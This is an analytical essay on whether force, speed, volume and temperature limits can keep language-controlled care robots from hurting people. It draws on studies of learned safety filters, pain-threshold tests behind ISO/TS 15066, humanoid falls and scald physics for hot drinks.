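
In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) replace the explicit record with a learned filter, a neural network that uses camera images and an instruction such as "avoid the milk box" to estimate whether the robot's next movement will lead to a violation. In simulation, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 76 to 46 per cent when the robot had to grasp and place an object, and from 84 to 72 per cent when it had to wipe a table. But with the filter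 the robot completed 40 per cent of the grasping runs, compared with all of them without it, and wiped away 6 per cent of the dirt instead of 62 per cent.

Part of the problem is perception. When Tabbara and colleagues gave their filter the exact positions of the objects, the collision rate in wiping fell to 48 per cent. In grasping it stayed at 46 per cent, so better vision alone would not be enough. They state that the filter doesn't guarantee the robot will obey a constraint.

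### Tool calls with fixed ranges

A designer can also limit the commands a model can issue. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a pouring robot at Imperial College London whose language model, Claude Sonnet 4, calls a small set of tools such as "pick" and "place" instead of specifying movements. The "pour" tool takes a target container, a tilt angle between zero and a fixed maximum, and a duration.

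Before the arm moves, the software checks that the call has the right fields, that its numbers are within range and that the named container is in the camera's map of the scene. A planner then turns the call into a prepared sequence of movements and replays the whole path in a three-dimensional model. It rejects the path if the arm can't reach or would hit something. The robot pours in stages, tilting and holding the container, with limits on the tilt angle, the turning speed and the length of each hold.

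Hong and colleagues ran ten trials on each of four tasks with water, coffee beans and solid objects such as eggs. The robot succeeded in 80, 70, 80 and 60 per cent of them, a mean of 72.5 per cent. A hand-written script averaged 50 per cent. It did slightly better than the system on the simplest task, with 90 per cent, but succeeded in only 10 per cent of trials in the most cluttered scene. Much of the system's reliability came from trying again after a failed plan. Without retries, the system's mean fell to 25 per cent.

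A trial counted as a success if the material reached the target container and the robot put the source container back, regardless of the amount poured. The gate checks reach, collisions and parameter ranges, but not how much liquid arrives or how hot it is. The system's record of a request contains only the source, the target and whether to pour, so "pour a bit" and "fill it up" give the same record. The two pours could differ only through the tilt angle and the duration. The researchers say the duration has bounds, but their printed definition requires only that it be positive. They also acknowledge that the system has no model of the liquid and no feedback during the pour.

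A bound on tilt can limit the volume if the designer knows the container. Suppose the robot tilts a full cylindrical cup of radius r by an angle θ and holds it there until the flow stops. As long as liquid still covers the whole base, the cup loses

V = π × r³ × tan θ

Tilting a full cup with a radius of 4 centimetres and a height of 12 releases 201 millilitres at 45 degrees and 50 at 14 degrees. Holding the tilt longer makes no difference, because the flow stops by itself. But the same cup filled to two thirds releases nothing at 45 degrees. A robot that must also pour from a nearly empty cup needs a much larger maximum angle, and at that angle a full cup would lose most of its contents. The maximum angle therefore has to vary with the fill level, which the robot must measure.

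### How well models recognise physical danger

All these designs rely on a model to notice the hazard. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues tested this in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (September 2025) with ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark that includes 319 written scenarios based on reports from US emergency departments. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each picked the most likely injury from four choices more than 90 per cent of the time. They did worse at judging the effect of an action, where the top score was 74 per cent. Models seem better at recognising that tea can burn than at working out whether moving the cup makes a burn more likely.

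Another part of the benchmark pairs 164 generated images with rules about the robot, such as a maximum load or a ban on touching hot things. The model must point to the objects the robot may handle, and it breaks the rule if any point lands on a forbidden object. Models broke the rules in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. For the temperature rules, they had to infer heat or cold from signs such as steam and frost, but a covered teapot may be hot without showing any steam.

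GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks was 40 percentage points lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which a robot could still prevent the injury were off by 0.75 seconds on average, which is longer than the 0.4 seconds or so that spilled tea takes to fall from a table 75 centimetres high.

Reasoning longer before answering reduced violations, especially for smaller models, though the GPT models did not improve steadily between medium and high effort. Additional training on only 200 examples gave one of Google's robotics models the lowest violation rate of all. But a robot needs quick answers, which limits how long a model can reason, and the smaller, faster models generally did worse.

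Those results are a year old, and the developers have since turned to what a robot should do about a hazard. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini Robotics 2 and ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for what it calls "agentic safety orchestration and uncertainty resolution". According to Digital Trends' *Google’s new AI gives robots better balance, smarter hands, and teamwork capabilities*, the benchmark tests whether a robot refuses a risky action or asks a person for help. The accompanying reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can also stop the robot when someone comes too close. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) stress speed as well as spatial reasoning, because a robot has to time its decisions to events around it.

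IT Brief UK reports that Google DeepMind calls ER 2 its safest robotics model so far on ASIMOV-2.0. A designer cannot tell from such a ranking whether the model still breaks the rules in 30 per cent of cases or in 3. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a newer model in November and listed safety among its improvements. Google DeepMind itself combines its models with traditional physical safety measures.

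In an outside comparison from 2026, Tabbara and colleagues showed eleven vision-language models 500 simulated images, half of them taken after the robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid. The most accurate model overall was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a predecessor of ER 2, which recognised 56.4 per cent of the failures and 95.2 per cent of the images without a failure. GPT-5.5 recognised 52.8 per cent of the failures, and four models recognised fewer than 2 per cent. One model recognised 86 per cent but raised false alarms on 64 per cent of the images without a failure.

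When hazards are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a context model is as accurate as ER 1.6 and a hazard is present in one of every 100 moments it checks. In 10,000 checks, it would catch 56 hazards, miss 44 and raise about 475 false alarms. The robot would slow down or ask a question unnecessarily about eight times for every hazard it caught. The accuracy figures are for knocked-over objects rather than scalds, so a tea robot's results could be better or worse.

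### When both models make the same mistake

Suppose one program reads the request and another sets the limit for the scene. The first chooses a dangerous force once in 100 requests, and the second sets the limit too high once in 20. If the errors are independent, both occur in one request out of 2,000. In general, the probability is

P(both) = p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

where p and q are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With a correlation of only 0.2, both errors occur in about one request out of 207, nearly ten times as often.

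The two programs' errors are probably correlated to some degree, since both may work from the same words. In Wu and colleagues' tests, "gently" produced an average grip of 3.7 newtons and "lightly" 14.5. A limit-setter that learned from the same data and allowed 50 per cent more than the usual force for each word would set limits of 5.6 newtons for "gently" and 21.8 for "lightly". Someone who said "lightly" and wanted 4 newtons would get 14.5, and the limit would not prevent this because the same misreading would have raised it too.

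The programs may also work from the same picture. If the camera doesn't pick up the steam, one program may pour a full cup while the other sets the limit for a cold drink. Using models from two companies would only partly help, since both may have learned from much of the same text and make the same mistake about how much tea "a bit" means.

SafeHumanoid avoids one of these problems. Its vision model receives an image and a fixed prompt but not the spoken request, so a misreading of "gently" can't affect the settings it retrieves. A separate sensor, such as a thermometer in the gripper, would help more because it can detect that a covered teapot is hot and its errors have nothing to do with language. None of the studies described here measured how often an interpreter and a limit-setter fail together, so the correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration.

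### Lowering the ceiling but never raising it

Defenders of context models can reply that the model doesn't need the power to do harm. The controller can enforce

limit = min(fixed ceiling, limit from context)

so that the model can tighten the limit for a child or a sharp tool, while nothing it produces can lift the limit above the fixed ceiling.

Suppose the ceiling is 30 newtons. The older woman's arm is badly bruised and can take only 10, and she says "gently", wanting 5.

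| Force the software chooses | Limit from context | Force on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 N | 10 N | 5 N |
| 25 N | 10 N | 10 N |
| 25 N | 28 N | 25 N |
| 200 N | 10 N | 10 N |
| 200 N | 300 N | 30 N |

In the last row, both programs make absurd errors, and the arm gets 30 newtons, the same as with the fixed ceiling alone. The reply therefore succeeds in part, because adding a context model cannot raise the largest force the robot may apply if a safety-rated function enforces the ceiling.

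The 30-newton ceiling doesn't help in the middle row, where two moderate errors put 25 newtons on an arm that can take 10. The ceiling allows forces between 10 and 30 newtons, all of which are harmful to this woman, so in that range she depends entirely on the two programs not failing together. The context model was supposed to be useful in this same range, since she doesn't need it below 10 newtons and the ceiling already protects her above 30.

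The rule can also fail during design. A manufacturer that would have chosen a ceiling of 15 newtons for a robot without a context model may choose 40 for a robot with one, because it expects the model to lower the limit when necessary. The software still never raises the ceiling, but including the model has led to a higher one. To prevent this, engineers would have to choose the ceiling as if the robot had no context model.

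A stricter version starts from the low limit and lets the model raise it, up to the ceiling, only after identifying the scene as safe. The robot would then stay gentle during a 1.4-second delay or a lost connection, whereas SafeHumanoid keeps using its most recent valid settings until new ones arrive. But starting low doesn't protect against a confident mistake. If the model overlooks the bruise, it will allow as much force as it would for a healthy arm.

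A rule that only tightens settings also needs a designer to decide in advance which direction is safer for each one. Less force is usually safer on a bruised arm, but the safer direction for damping is less clear. SafeHumanoid raises damping near people to keep the robot's arm from moving abruptly, but heavy damping also makes that arm harder for a person to push away quickly.

*GPTAlly* (Bastin, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) shows why a one-way rule is needed. The system uses a language model to infer how safe a person feels and adjusts the robot's safety parameters accordingly. The paper reports that the model's estimates resembled people's own and that it averaged 80 per cent accuracy in decision-making. But feeling safe is poor evidence of being safe, since several people in the BRIDGE study believed that the force on their arm had changed when it had not. If parameters could loosen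 whenever someone seemed relaxed, a person with little feeling in her arm might receive the most force.

The model doesn't need to judge all of the context. The woman's carer could lower the ceiling to 10 newtons on the day the robot arrives, and the controller would apply that limit to every request, however the software interpreted her words. The model would then have to judge only what changes from minute to minute, such as whether the pot is hot or a child has come into the kitchen.

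## Do contact limits prevent crushing and collision injuries?

When every program above the controller gets a request wrong, the fixed limit is the only protection left, so it has to be safe. The limits for industrial robots come partly from experiments in which healthy adults reported when pressure began to hurt. Researchers use pain as a stand-in for injury because they can't deliberately injure volunteers.

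### How researchers in Mainz measured pain

In *Kollaborierende Roboter* (2014), Muttray, Melia and colleagues measured the pain thresholds of 100 healthy adults at the University of Mainz, in a project for the German accident insurers. The 57 men and 43 women were aged 18 to 66. Half were under 32, and 40 worked in the metal industry. The researchers tested 29 points on the body that a factory robot might press, from the forehead to the calf, three times each.

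A machine pushed a nearly flat, square probe with rounded edges, about 1.9 square centimetres in area, straight against the skin. The force rose by 5 newtons a second at most points, and by 2 newtons a second at the temple, jaw muscle and neck. The volunteers pressed a button when the pressure turned into barely noticeable pain, and the probe withdrew. The force at that moment was the person's pain threshold. A pressure-sensitive foil on the probe recorded where the skin took the most load. The foil didn't cover the corners, where the pressure was often highest, so the researchers estimated the peaks there from neighbouring readings.

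Pain thresholds varied widely between people. On the jaw muscle, the median was 15 newtons, but a tenth of the volunteers felt pain by 9 newtons and another tenth only above 26. On the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, and the corresponding figures were 35 and 102. Women had lower thresholds than men at every point tested, and metalworkers mostly had higher ones than the other volunteers. Age made little difference, although nobody in the study was older than 66.

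The researchers inspected the skin after each measurement and mostly saw redness that faded within minutes. In 12,047 measurements they found 16 small bruises, on ten people, all on the pelvis, thigh or calf. No bruise appeared after just one press on a spot, so they suspected that repeated presses had a cumulative effect. They concluded that pain thresholds are a safe limit for clamping forces in healthy people, but warned that this result does not readily apply to people who are ill.

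### One limit for people with different thresholds

Each volunteer stopped the machine at their own pain threshold, but a standard has to set one limit for everybody. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, explain that the 2016 specification uses the third quartile, the force or pressure below which three quarters of the measured thresholds lie. At the limit, therefore, about three in four people have begun to feel pain.

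This weakens the link between the Mainz results and the limit. The researchers saw few bruises when the probe stopped at each person's own threshold, but a robot working at the limit would exceed that threshold for most people. That is also hard to reconcile with the specification's aim. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, unintended contact must not go beyond the onset of pain or cause even slight injuries.

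The Mainz study supplied only the pressure limits for clamping. The force limits are older. According to DGUV, the insurers' research institute derived them by searching the literature and databases for injuries from external forces, setting initial values and applying estimated factors. Muttray and colleagues quote the criterion in the insurers' early recommendations, which ruled out bleeding wounds, fractures and other lasting damage to the skeleton, though a force can easily hurt without causing any of these.

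The specification permits 65 newtons on the face, but nine in ten Mainz volunteers had felt pain by 26 newtons on the jaw muscle. With a part as small as the Mainz probe, the pressure limit might stop the robot before it reached 65 newtons, but with a broad pad only the force limit would matter.

### What later volunteers felt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, ran three studies to check the limits and fill the gaps. Behrens and Pliske report about 29,000 results from five groups of 11 to 41 working-age adults. For clamping, an experimenter used a hand crank to push a probe against the body until the volunteer signalled slight pain. For impacts, the experimenters swung a pendulum of roughly 6 or 16 kilograms at a strapped-down body part. They raised its speed in small steps, to at most 1.25 metres per second, until the volunteer said "stop". Sleep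 masks and headphones kept volunteers from tensing before the blow.

The researchers used an aluminium probe, 14 millimetres square with edges rounded to a radius of 2 millimetres, and a larger foam pad that spread the force. The table compares the 2016 force limits with the third quartiles for the foam pad, in the rounded form that Behrens and Pliske recommend for future standards. A range means they give values for several points in the region.

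| Body region | Trapped, 2016 limit | Trapped, later tests | Free to recoil, 2016 limit | Brief blow, later tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 70–100 N | 130 N | 80–130 N |
| Face | 65 N | 50 N | 65 N | 70 N |
| Neck | 150 N | 50–60 N | 300 N | 80 N |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 70–100 N | 420 N | 110–200 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 60–90 N | 280 N | 110–120 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 60 N | 220 N | 80 N |
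| Pelvis | 180 N | 100 N | 360 N | 150 N |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 N | 70–100 N | 300 N | 130–160 N |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 90–110 N | 320 N | 150–190 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 130–190 N | 280 N | 250–480 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 160–170 N | 440 N | 220–310 N |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 150 N | 260 N | 270–280 N |

For a trapped body part, the later values are lower than the 2016 limits in ten of the twelve regions, and less than half as high on the neck and back. Only the lower legs and most points on the hand could take more than the 2016 limits allow. From the neck down, the 2016 limits for a brief blow are twice the clamping limits, but the measured ratio in those regions ranged from 1.2 at the breastbone to 2.8 at a finger joint. Doubling the clamping limits therefore allows too much on the neck and most of the trunk if the aim is to avoid pain, and perhaps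 too little on the fingers.

The pressure results differ even more. To check their methods against the Mainz study, Behrens and Pliske had a control group repeat the clamping tests with the aluminium probe. Their recommended pressure limits were lower than the Mainz values at every tested point except the pelvic bone. They recommend 60 newtons per square centimetre instead of 190 on the forearm muscle, and 60 instead of 200 on the ball of the thumb. They reject the Mainz pressures as a measure of people's pain thresholds and recommend replacing them.

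The control group had only 11 people, against 100 in Mainz, which is a reason for caution. But the forces at which the two groups felt pain were much closer than the pressures, which suggests that the difference comes more from how the studies calculated peak pressure than from what people can bear. Another sign that the Mainz pressures may be too high is that, at 18 of the 28 points the institute tested, they exceed the pressure at which its volunteers felt pain from a brief blow. They should be lower, because people usually tolerate more in a brief blow than in a sustained squeeze. Behrens and Pliske add that a South Korean study completed in 2019 gave results similar to theirs.

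Another Korean study, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, measured when clamping began to hurt volunteers and when the pain became the most they could bear. Pain began below the 2016 limits, and the maximum bearable threshold was above them. Even at that upper threshold, the researchers saw minor bruising in very few people.

The 2016 values are too loose to prevent pain in most of the body, but they may well be cautious as limits on injury in healthy adults, because volunteers bore more than the limit with hardly a bruise. Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots called the values conservative in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016). *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (Demaitre, 2016) reports the view that the onset of pain is an unsuitable threshold because it would restrict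 force and pressure so much.

Zanella and colleagues say newer studies replaced worst-case tabulated limits with values measured for each part of the body. The term "worst-case" does not fit the table well, since it allows 300 newtons on the neck, where the later estimate is 80.

### The revision of the biomechanical data

ISO has begun to revise the data. According to *Collaborative Safety*, the project's entry at the German standards institute DIN, work on the first part of a new ISO 15066, covering biomechanical thresholds and data, started on 23 June 2025. The entry lists the 2016 specification as the previous edition. The new part's title covers physical contact with robots "or moving machine parts", while the 2016 title refers only to collaborative robots.

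ISO/AWI 15066-1 is an approved work item, meaning the committee has agreed to write the document but has not yet put a draft to a vote or announced a publication date. DGUV expects the next revision to take its newer test results into account, but the committee has not yet said which values it will adopt. The 2016 values apply until it does.

New limit values will not fully account for pain, because a single value for each body part averages over differences between people and between types of contact. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* notes that pain depends on the size of the contact surface and the type of stimulus, and cites work by Tashani and colleagues in which obese people had a significantly lower pain threshold.

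### The people and body parts left out

The people most likely to need a care robot are missing from the Mainz data. Muttray and colleagues excluded anyone with osteoporosis that had weakened the bones, a skin disease, impaired nerve function or a clotting disorder. They also excluded pregnant women and people taking painkillers or blood thinners, including aspirin. One volunteer left the study for medical reasons after two measurements in one session each caused a bruise. These precautions were sensible, but because of them the study provides no evidence about an 80-year-old who takes a blood thinner and bruises when someone grips her arm.

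Pain may also be a poor warning for her. The method relies on pain beginning well before damage, but that margin may be much smaller in a person with thin skin. The specification's limits do not account for this.

The German studies also recruited only adults, and *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes a Korean impact study with 37 people aged 19 to 32. A child's head is at the height of an adult's hip, so a blow that the designer expected to land on a pelvis may land on a face. The 2016 limits are 360 newtons for the pelvis and 65 for the face. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists a study by Paez-Granados and Billard that used crash tests to assess injuries to adults and children from service robots. Such crash tests seem a better starting point for a home than pain thresholds from factory staff.

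Some body parts are too dangerous to test. The Mainz researchers left out the eyes and larynx, and the female breast because of its sensitivity. The Magdeburg physicians would not allow tests on the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it, and a volunteer might have lost consciousness and fallen. Behrens and Pliske estimated the neck muscle's limits by multiplying those for the jaw muscle by 1.1, because the two muscles had shown similar thresholds in Mainz.

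The gap is serious for a robot that feeds someone, since its spoon passes close to the eyes and throat. The face limit is based on the jaw muscle and doesn't apply to the eye. A designer has to keep the spoon away from the eyes and throat or make it too soft and weak to harm them, because choosing a smaller number from the table won't solve the problem.

### Points, edges and pressure that lasts

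The hardest probe in the Fraunhofer tests had an edge rounded to 2 millimetres. A fork, a comb or a pair of scissors is much sharper, and the researchers' pressure limits do not cover cutting or piercing. Nelson Shea said, for example, that a robot handling a knife needs a guard between it and people, even if the robot is weak enough to satisfy the force limits.

Researchers study such injuries on substitutes for living people. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes experiments on pig skin that related injury to the robot's effective mass, its speed and the shape of the part that struck the skin. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) covers initial experiments of this kind for the human hand. These experiments address injury more directly than pain thresholds do, but dead tissue doesn't bruise as living tissue does. Someone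 also still has to judge how closely pig skin resembles the skin on an old person's forearm.

The specification's clamping limits also don't depend on time, so they allow the same force after two minutes as after two seconds. A hand caught under a stopped robot may stay there until somebody frees it. In the Mainz tests, the force on the fingertip took about 12 seconds to reach the median pain threshold of 58 newtons, and it stopped as soon as the volunteer pressed the button. The results don't establish that two minutes of clamping is safe, because no volunteer endured the pressure for that long after it began to hurt.

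*Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* reports that clamping and squeezing are the most common injuries from industrial robots.

Repetition may be the larger problem for a washing robot. All the Mainz bruises appeared after at least a second round of measurements. Muttray and colleagues argued that this hardly mattered in factories, where a robot is unlikely to trap the same body part twice within a short time. But a robot wiping a forearm presses the same skin repeatedly. If it misreads "firmly", it applies excess force on every stroke, and none of these tests provides a limit for that many repetitions.

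### A robot that falls on someone

A contact limit depends on the controller to determine how hard the robot pushes, but gravity determines the force when a two-legged robot loses its balance. According to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), and safety engineers worry that one could crush a person if it lost power.

The energy involved is far beyond anything in the limits. Suppose an 80-kilogram robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres. It releases

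E = m × g × h = 80 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 630 joules

In the specification's spring model, the chest limit of 280 newtons for a brief blow corresponds to about 1.6 joules. The fall releases roughly 400 times as much. Not all of it would go into the person underneath, but even a twentieth would be about 20 times the 1.6 joules. The energy of the fall depends on the robot's mass and height, so reducing its speed or force in response to the word "gently" does not change it.

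Manufacturers deal with falls in different ways. The German company Neura Robotics makes a two-legged robot that weighs 176 pounds (80 kilograms), and its founder says it will try to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapse onto itself. Dexmate, a California company, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base to keep its robot upright. Makers told the newspaper that they knew of no one who had been seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. A humanoid did kick a small child during a performance in China. The lack of known serious injuries is weak evidence of safety because so few of these machines have been near people so far.

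The planned standard for such robots is ISO 25785-1, which Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, described in a talk reported by ZDNet Korea. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, with publication planned for about May 2028. The committee found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is, so the standard will cover any industrial mobile robot that must keep balancing to stay upright, including four-legged ones. A humanoid used in a home, for example to serve tea, would probably need a different standard.

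### Which robots the limits bind

ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 cover industrial robots. The tea robot and the washing robot in a private home are not industrial robots, so a manufacturer could ignore the whole table without breaching either document. The standard for non-medical personal care robots is ISO 13482, from 2014. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that a new edition was in the final stage of approval but not yet published. That article is an AI-written summary of a guide in a French trade magazine, so its details need checking against the official documents.

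The maker of a care robot may borrow the industrial limits, which is better than having none. But the Mainz researchers had employees in mind when they interpreted their results. They saw no need to adjust the limits for age. They also accepted that very anxious people had probably stayed away from the study, because workers beside robots were likely to be less afraid of a slight squeeze. Both judgments are reasonable for factory workers but much less so for nursing home residents.

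A robot's use decides which standard applies. Le Fil Robotique notes that the same humanoid may come under different rules on a production line and as a service robot. Franklin places humanoids on the border between industrial and service-robot standards, and says that her committee is drawing the scope of ISO 25785-1 carefully to avoid overlapping with ISO 13482. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

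These standards are voluntary, although Franklin points out that companies have little choice once customers or regulators ask for certification. The European Union's Machinery Regulation is law. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, and Le Fil Robotique reports that the recent delays to parts of the EU's AI Act do not postpone it. Manufacturers will have to show that their machines conform, usually by following harmonised standards, which the EU recognises for this purpose.

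For walking robots, those standards do not exist yet. The French guide reviews five ISO texts on humanoids and legged robots, none of which had been published. From January, manufacturers will have a legal duty to make home humanoids safe, but there will be no agreed limit on how hard a robot may press on a resident's arm. Manufacturers can still do their own risk assessments and measurements, but two companies may set very different force limits for the same task.

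### What a misread "firmly" or "quickly" can still do

The Fraunhofer data allow a rough estimate for the washing robot. Behrens and Pliske found that pain thresholds roughly follow a lognormal distribution. For the forearm muscle under the foam pad, the median was 75.5 newtons and the third quartile 104.3, which gives a sigma of about 0.48. If the software misreads "firmly" as 200 newtons and the controller cuts this to the 2016 forearm limit of 160, about 94 per cent of the measured thresholds would lie below the applied force. The limit would probably prevent a fracture in a healthy adult, but nearly everyone would find the wash painful.

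With a ceiling of 30 newtons, the share falls to about 3 per cent, but only for the foam pad. Under the small aluminium probe, the median threshold was 35.1 newtons and the third quartile 64, and the same calculation puts about 43 per cent of thresholds below 30 newtons. If the cloth slips and a hard corner touches the skin, a ceiling meant to be cautious would therefore allow a force that hurts almost half of healthy adults. The probe estimate is based on only 11 people, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but 30 newtons clearly hurts more people under the probe than under the pad.

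The limit for "quickly" can be recalculated by putting the newer forces into the earlier speed formula, again for a robot with an effective mass of 11 kilograms. The permitted speed of a blow drops from 0.60 to 0.24 metres per second for the chest and from 1.29 to 0.34 for the neck. For a free hand, it drops only from 1.36 to 1.21 at the most sensitive point. A robot that obeys the 2016 limits could therefore hit someone's chest at two and a half times the pain-limit speed calculated from the later data.

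The evidence is strongest for a single, brief contact between a broad, smooth, padded tool and the hand, forearm or lower leg of a healthy working-age adult. In that case, the limits should keep a misreading from causing more than pain and perhaps a small bruise. For the trunk and neck, the same claim relies on a larger gap between pain and injury, which the volunteer tests only partly support. The tests provide no support for the claim when contact involves eyes, sharp tools, children or frail people.

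The older woman with the bruised forearm would not have passed the medical screening in Mainz, so her carer cannot base a contact limit on the table.

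## What bounds a scald

A robot can pour boiling water on somebody's hand while obeying every force and speed limit in the industrial standards, because it can tilt the pot slowly and never touch anyone. If the software takes "a bit more" to mean 120 millilitres and the cup has room for 70, the other 50 will overflow, and a controller that monitors only force and speed won't detect the problem.

### How temperature and time combine

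Much of what engineers know about burn times goes back to experiments that Moritz and Henriques published in 1947. *Damage integral and other predictive formulas for nonisothermal heating during laser exposure* describes how they applied heated water or oil to human and pig skin and looked for redness. The temperatures ran from 44 to 60 °C and the exposures from 3 seconds to 5 hours. Damage grew in proportion to time but exponentially with temperature, as in a simple chemical reaction. Henriques therefore took the equation that chemists use for reaction rates and added up the damage over the whole exposure:

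Ω = ∫ A × e^(−E / (R × T)) dt

T is the temperature, in kelvins, of the living cells at the base of the epidermis, the outer layer of the skin, and t is the time in seconds. R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. A and E are constants that describe skin. A is about 3.1 × 10⁹⁸ per second, and E is about 628,000 joules per mole, close to the energy needed to break down most proteins.

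*Modeling Skin Injury from Hot Spills on Clothing* (Log, 2017) defines the result, Ω (omega), as minus the natural logarithm of the fraction of cells left undamaged. At an Ω of 0.1, about 90 per cent of the cells are undamaged, and at an Ω of 1, about 37 per cent are. Henriques took an Ω of 0.53 to mean a reversible injury and an Ω of 1 to mean the death of the epidermis down to its base.

With these constants, each extra degree near 55 °C roughly doubles the rate of damage, and going from 50 to 60 °C multiplies it by about 1,100. The absolute times are less certain, because lowering E by 0.7 per cent cuts the predicted time to a burn to about a fifth, and Log notes that published values of the constants vary significantly.

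Safety advice usually quotes times based on the 1947 work. The middle column below combines figures from *Water Temperature From Hot Water Outlets in a Major Public Hospital*, BMJ Group's *More than US$500 for each emergency care visit*, the Government of South Australia's *Hot water safety* and a page of the same name by BPC, a regulator in the state of Victoria. The last column comes from *Evidence-based injury prediction data for the water temperature and duration of exposure* (2017), for which Andrews, Kimble and colleagues scalded anaesthetised young pigs and recorded which wounds had not closed after 21 days.

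| Water temperature | Usual figure for a serious burn in an adult | Pig skin still unhealed after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 49–50 °C | 5 to 9 minutes | more than 10 minutes |
| 54–55 °C | 20 to 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 60 °C | 3 to 5 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 68–70 °C | 1 second | more than 15 seconds |

Between 50 and 60 °C, the usual scald times shrink about 60-fold, much less than the 1,100-fold increase in the damage rate, because heat first has to pass through the epidermis. Much of a short exposure is over before the cells underneath are hot.

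The two columns also differ. According to the Australian pages, five seconds at 60 °C is enough to burn through the full thickness of the skin. In the pigs, a five-second splash damaged the dermis, the thick layer under the epidermis, to half its depth only at 75 °C or hotter. Only splashes at 85 °C or hotter left wounds open after three weeks. Part of the gap is probably due to definitions, because Henriques's threshold marks the death of the epidermis, not the whole skin. The shorter times are safer for setting a limit.

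### Thin skin and wet clothes

Children scald faster than adults because their skin is thinner. Abraham and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive method to predict and quantify scald burns from beverage spills*, put a child's dermis at 70 per cent of an adult's thickness or less. The time heat takes to spread through a layer grows with the square of its thickness, so heat crosses a layer 70 per cent as thick in about half the time. South Australia's government says a scald at 60 °C takes one second for a child and five for an adult. The firefighters' union IAFF points out that the same spill also covers a larger share of a child's body. Older people often have thinner skin too, and they may be slower to pull away.

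Epidermis thickness, which varies between healthy adults, also affects how severe a scald is. Log simulated a lap covered by cotton one millimetre thick and just soaked with water at 85 °C. Ω was 0.79 with an epidermis of 60 micrometres and 1.21 with one of 40 micrometres.

In Log's base case, with an epidermis of 50 micrometres, the cotton cooled the water to about 81 °C. Ω reached 0.97 if the cloth stayed on, 0.83 if it was removed after 5 seconds, and 0.48 if it was removed after 2.5 seconds. Few people who need a robot's help with washing could remove their trousers in 2.5 seconds, so the damage will mostly be done before anyone can respond.

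The temperature of the spill had a much larger effect. Ω was 0.23 at 80 °C and 4.27 at 90 °C, nearly 19 times as high. Log treats these values as a minimum, since a real spill usually involves more water than the cloth can hold.

Abraham and colleagues tested larger spills by pouring the contents of 237, 355 and 473 millilitre cups through a layer of cotton onto glass, which takes up heat much as skin does. They checked the method with 50 °C water on Abraham's forearm, then used a computer model to calculate burn depths from the surface temperatures. A larger spill wetted a wider area but did not make the surface any hotter, because the cotton was already saturated and the rest ran off. At all three volumes, burns reached the middle of an adult's dermis at about 82 °C, and the researchers expect a lower temperature for children.

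Misreading "a bit more" therefore mainly changes how much skin the tea burns. The depth of the burn depends mainly on the temperature of the pot. The exception is tea that can't run off, such as tea in a shoe or between a seated person's thighs. In Log's model, making the cloth 10 per cent thicker let it hold 10 per cent more hot water and raised Ω from 0.97 to 1.29.

### How hot a drink needs to be

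Tea is poured much hotter than people like to drink it. Abraham and Diller (2019), in *A Review of Hot Beverage Temperatures*, estimate that tea brewed at 93 °C is still at 88 to 91 °C when it reaches the cup. Brown and Diller (2008), in *Calculating the optimum temperature for serving hot beverages*, report that hot drinks are frequently served at 71 to 85 °C. They built a score that weighs the burn hazard against the drinker's sense of warmth, and it was best at 57.8 °C. That optimum depends on how heavily the score counts a burn, just as the fractile rule's answer depends on the cost ratio.

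Taste tests give somewhat higher figures. In three studies that Abraham and Diller review, people rated coffee served at fixed temperatures, and the favourites were 68, 71 and 71 °C. In two others, people mixed hot and cool coffee until they liked it, and the averages were 60 and 63 °C. People may choose a cooler drink when they control the temperature themselves, though the studies also used different coffees and drinkers. Abraham and Diller recommend serving at 54 to 71 °C. They expect tea drinkers to have similar preferences but know of no study that tested this. Both have worked on scald lawsuits, so they have an interest in the subject, but the preference data come mostly from other researchers.

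The upper end of that range is only 4 degrees below the temperature at which five-second splashes damaged the pigs' skin to half its depth. A care robot would do better to serve drinks at 60 °C or below, which many people would still accept.

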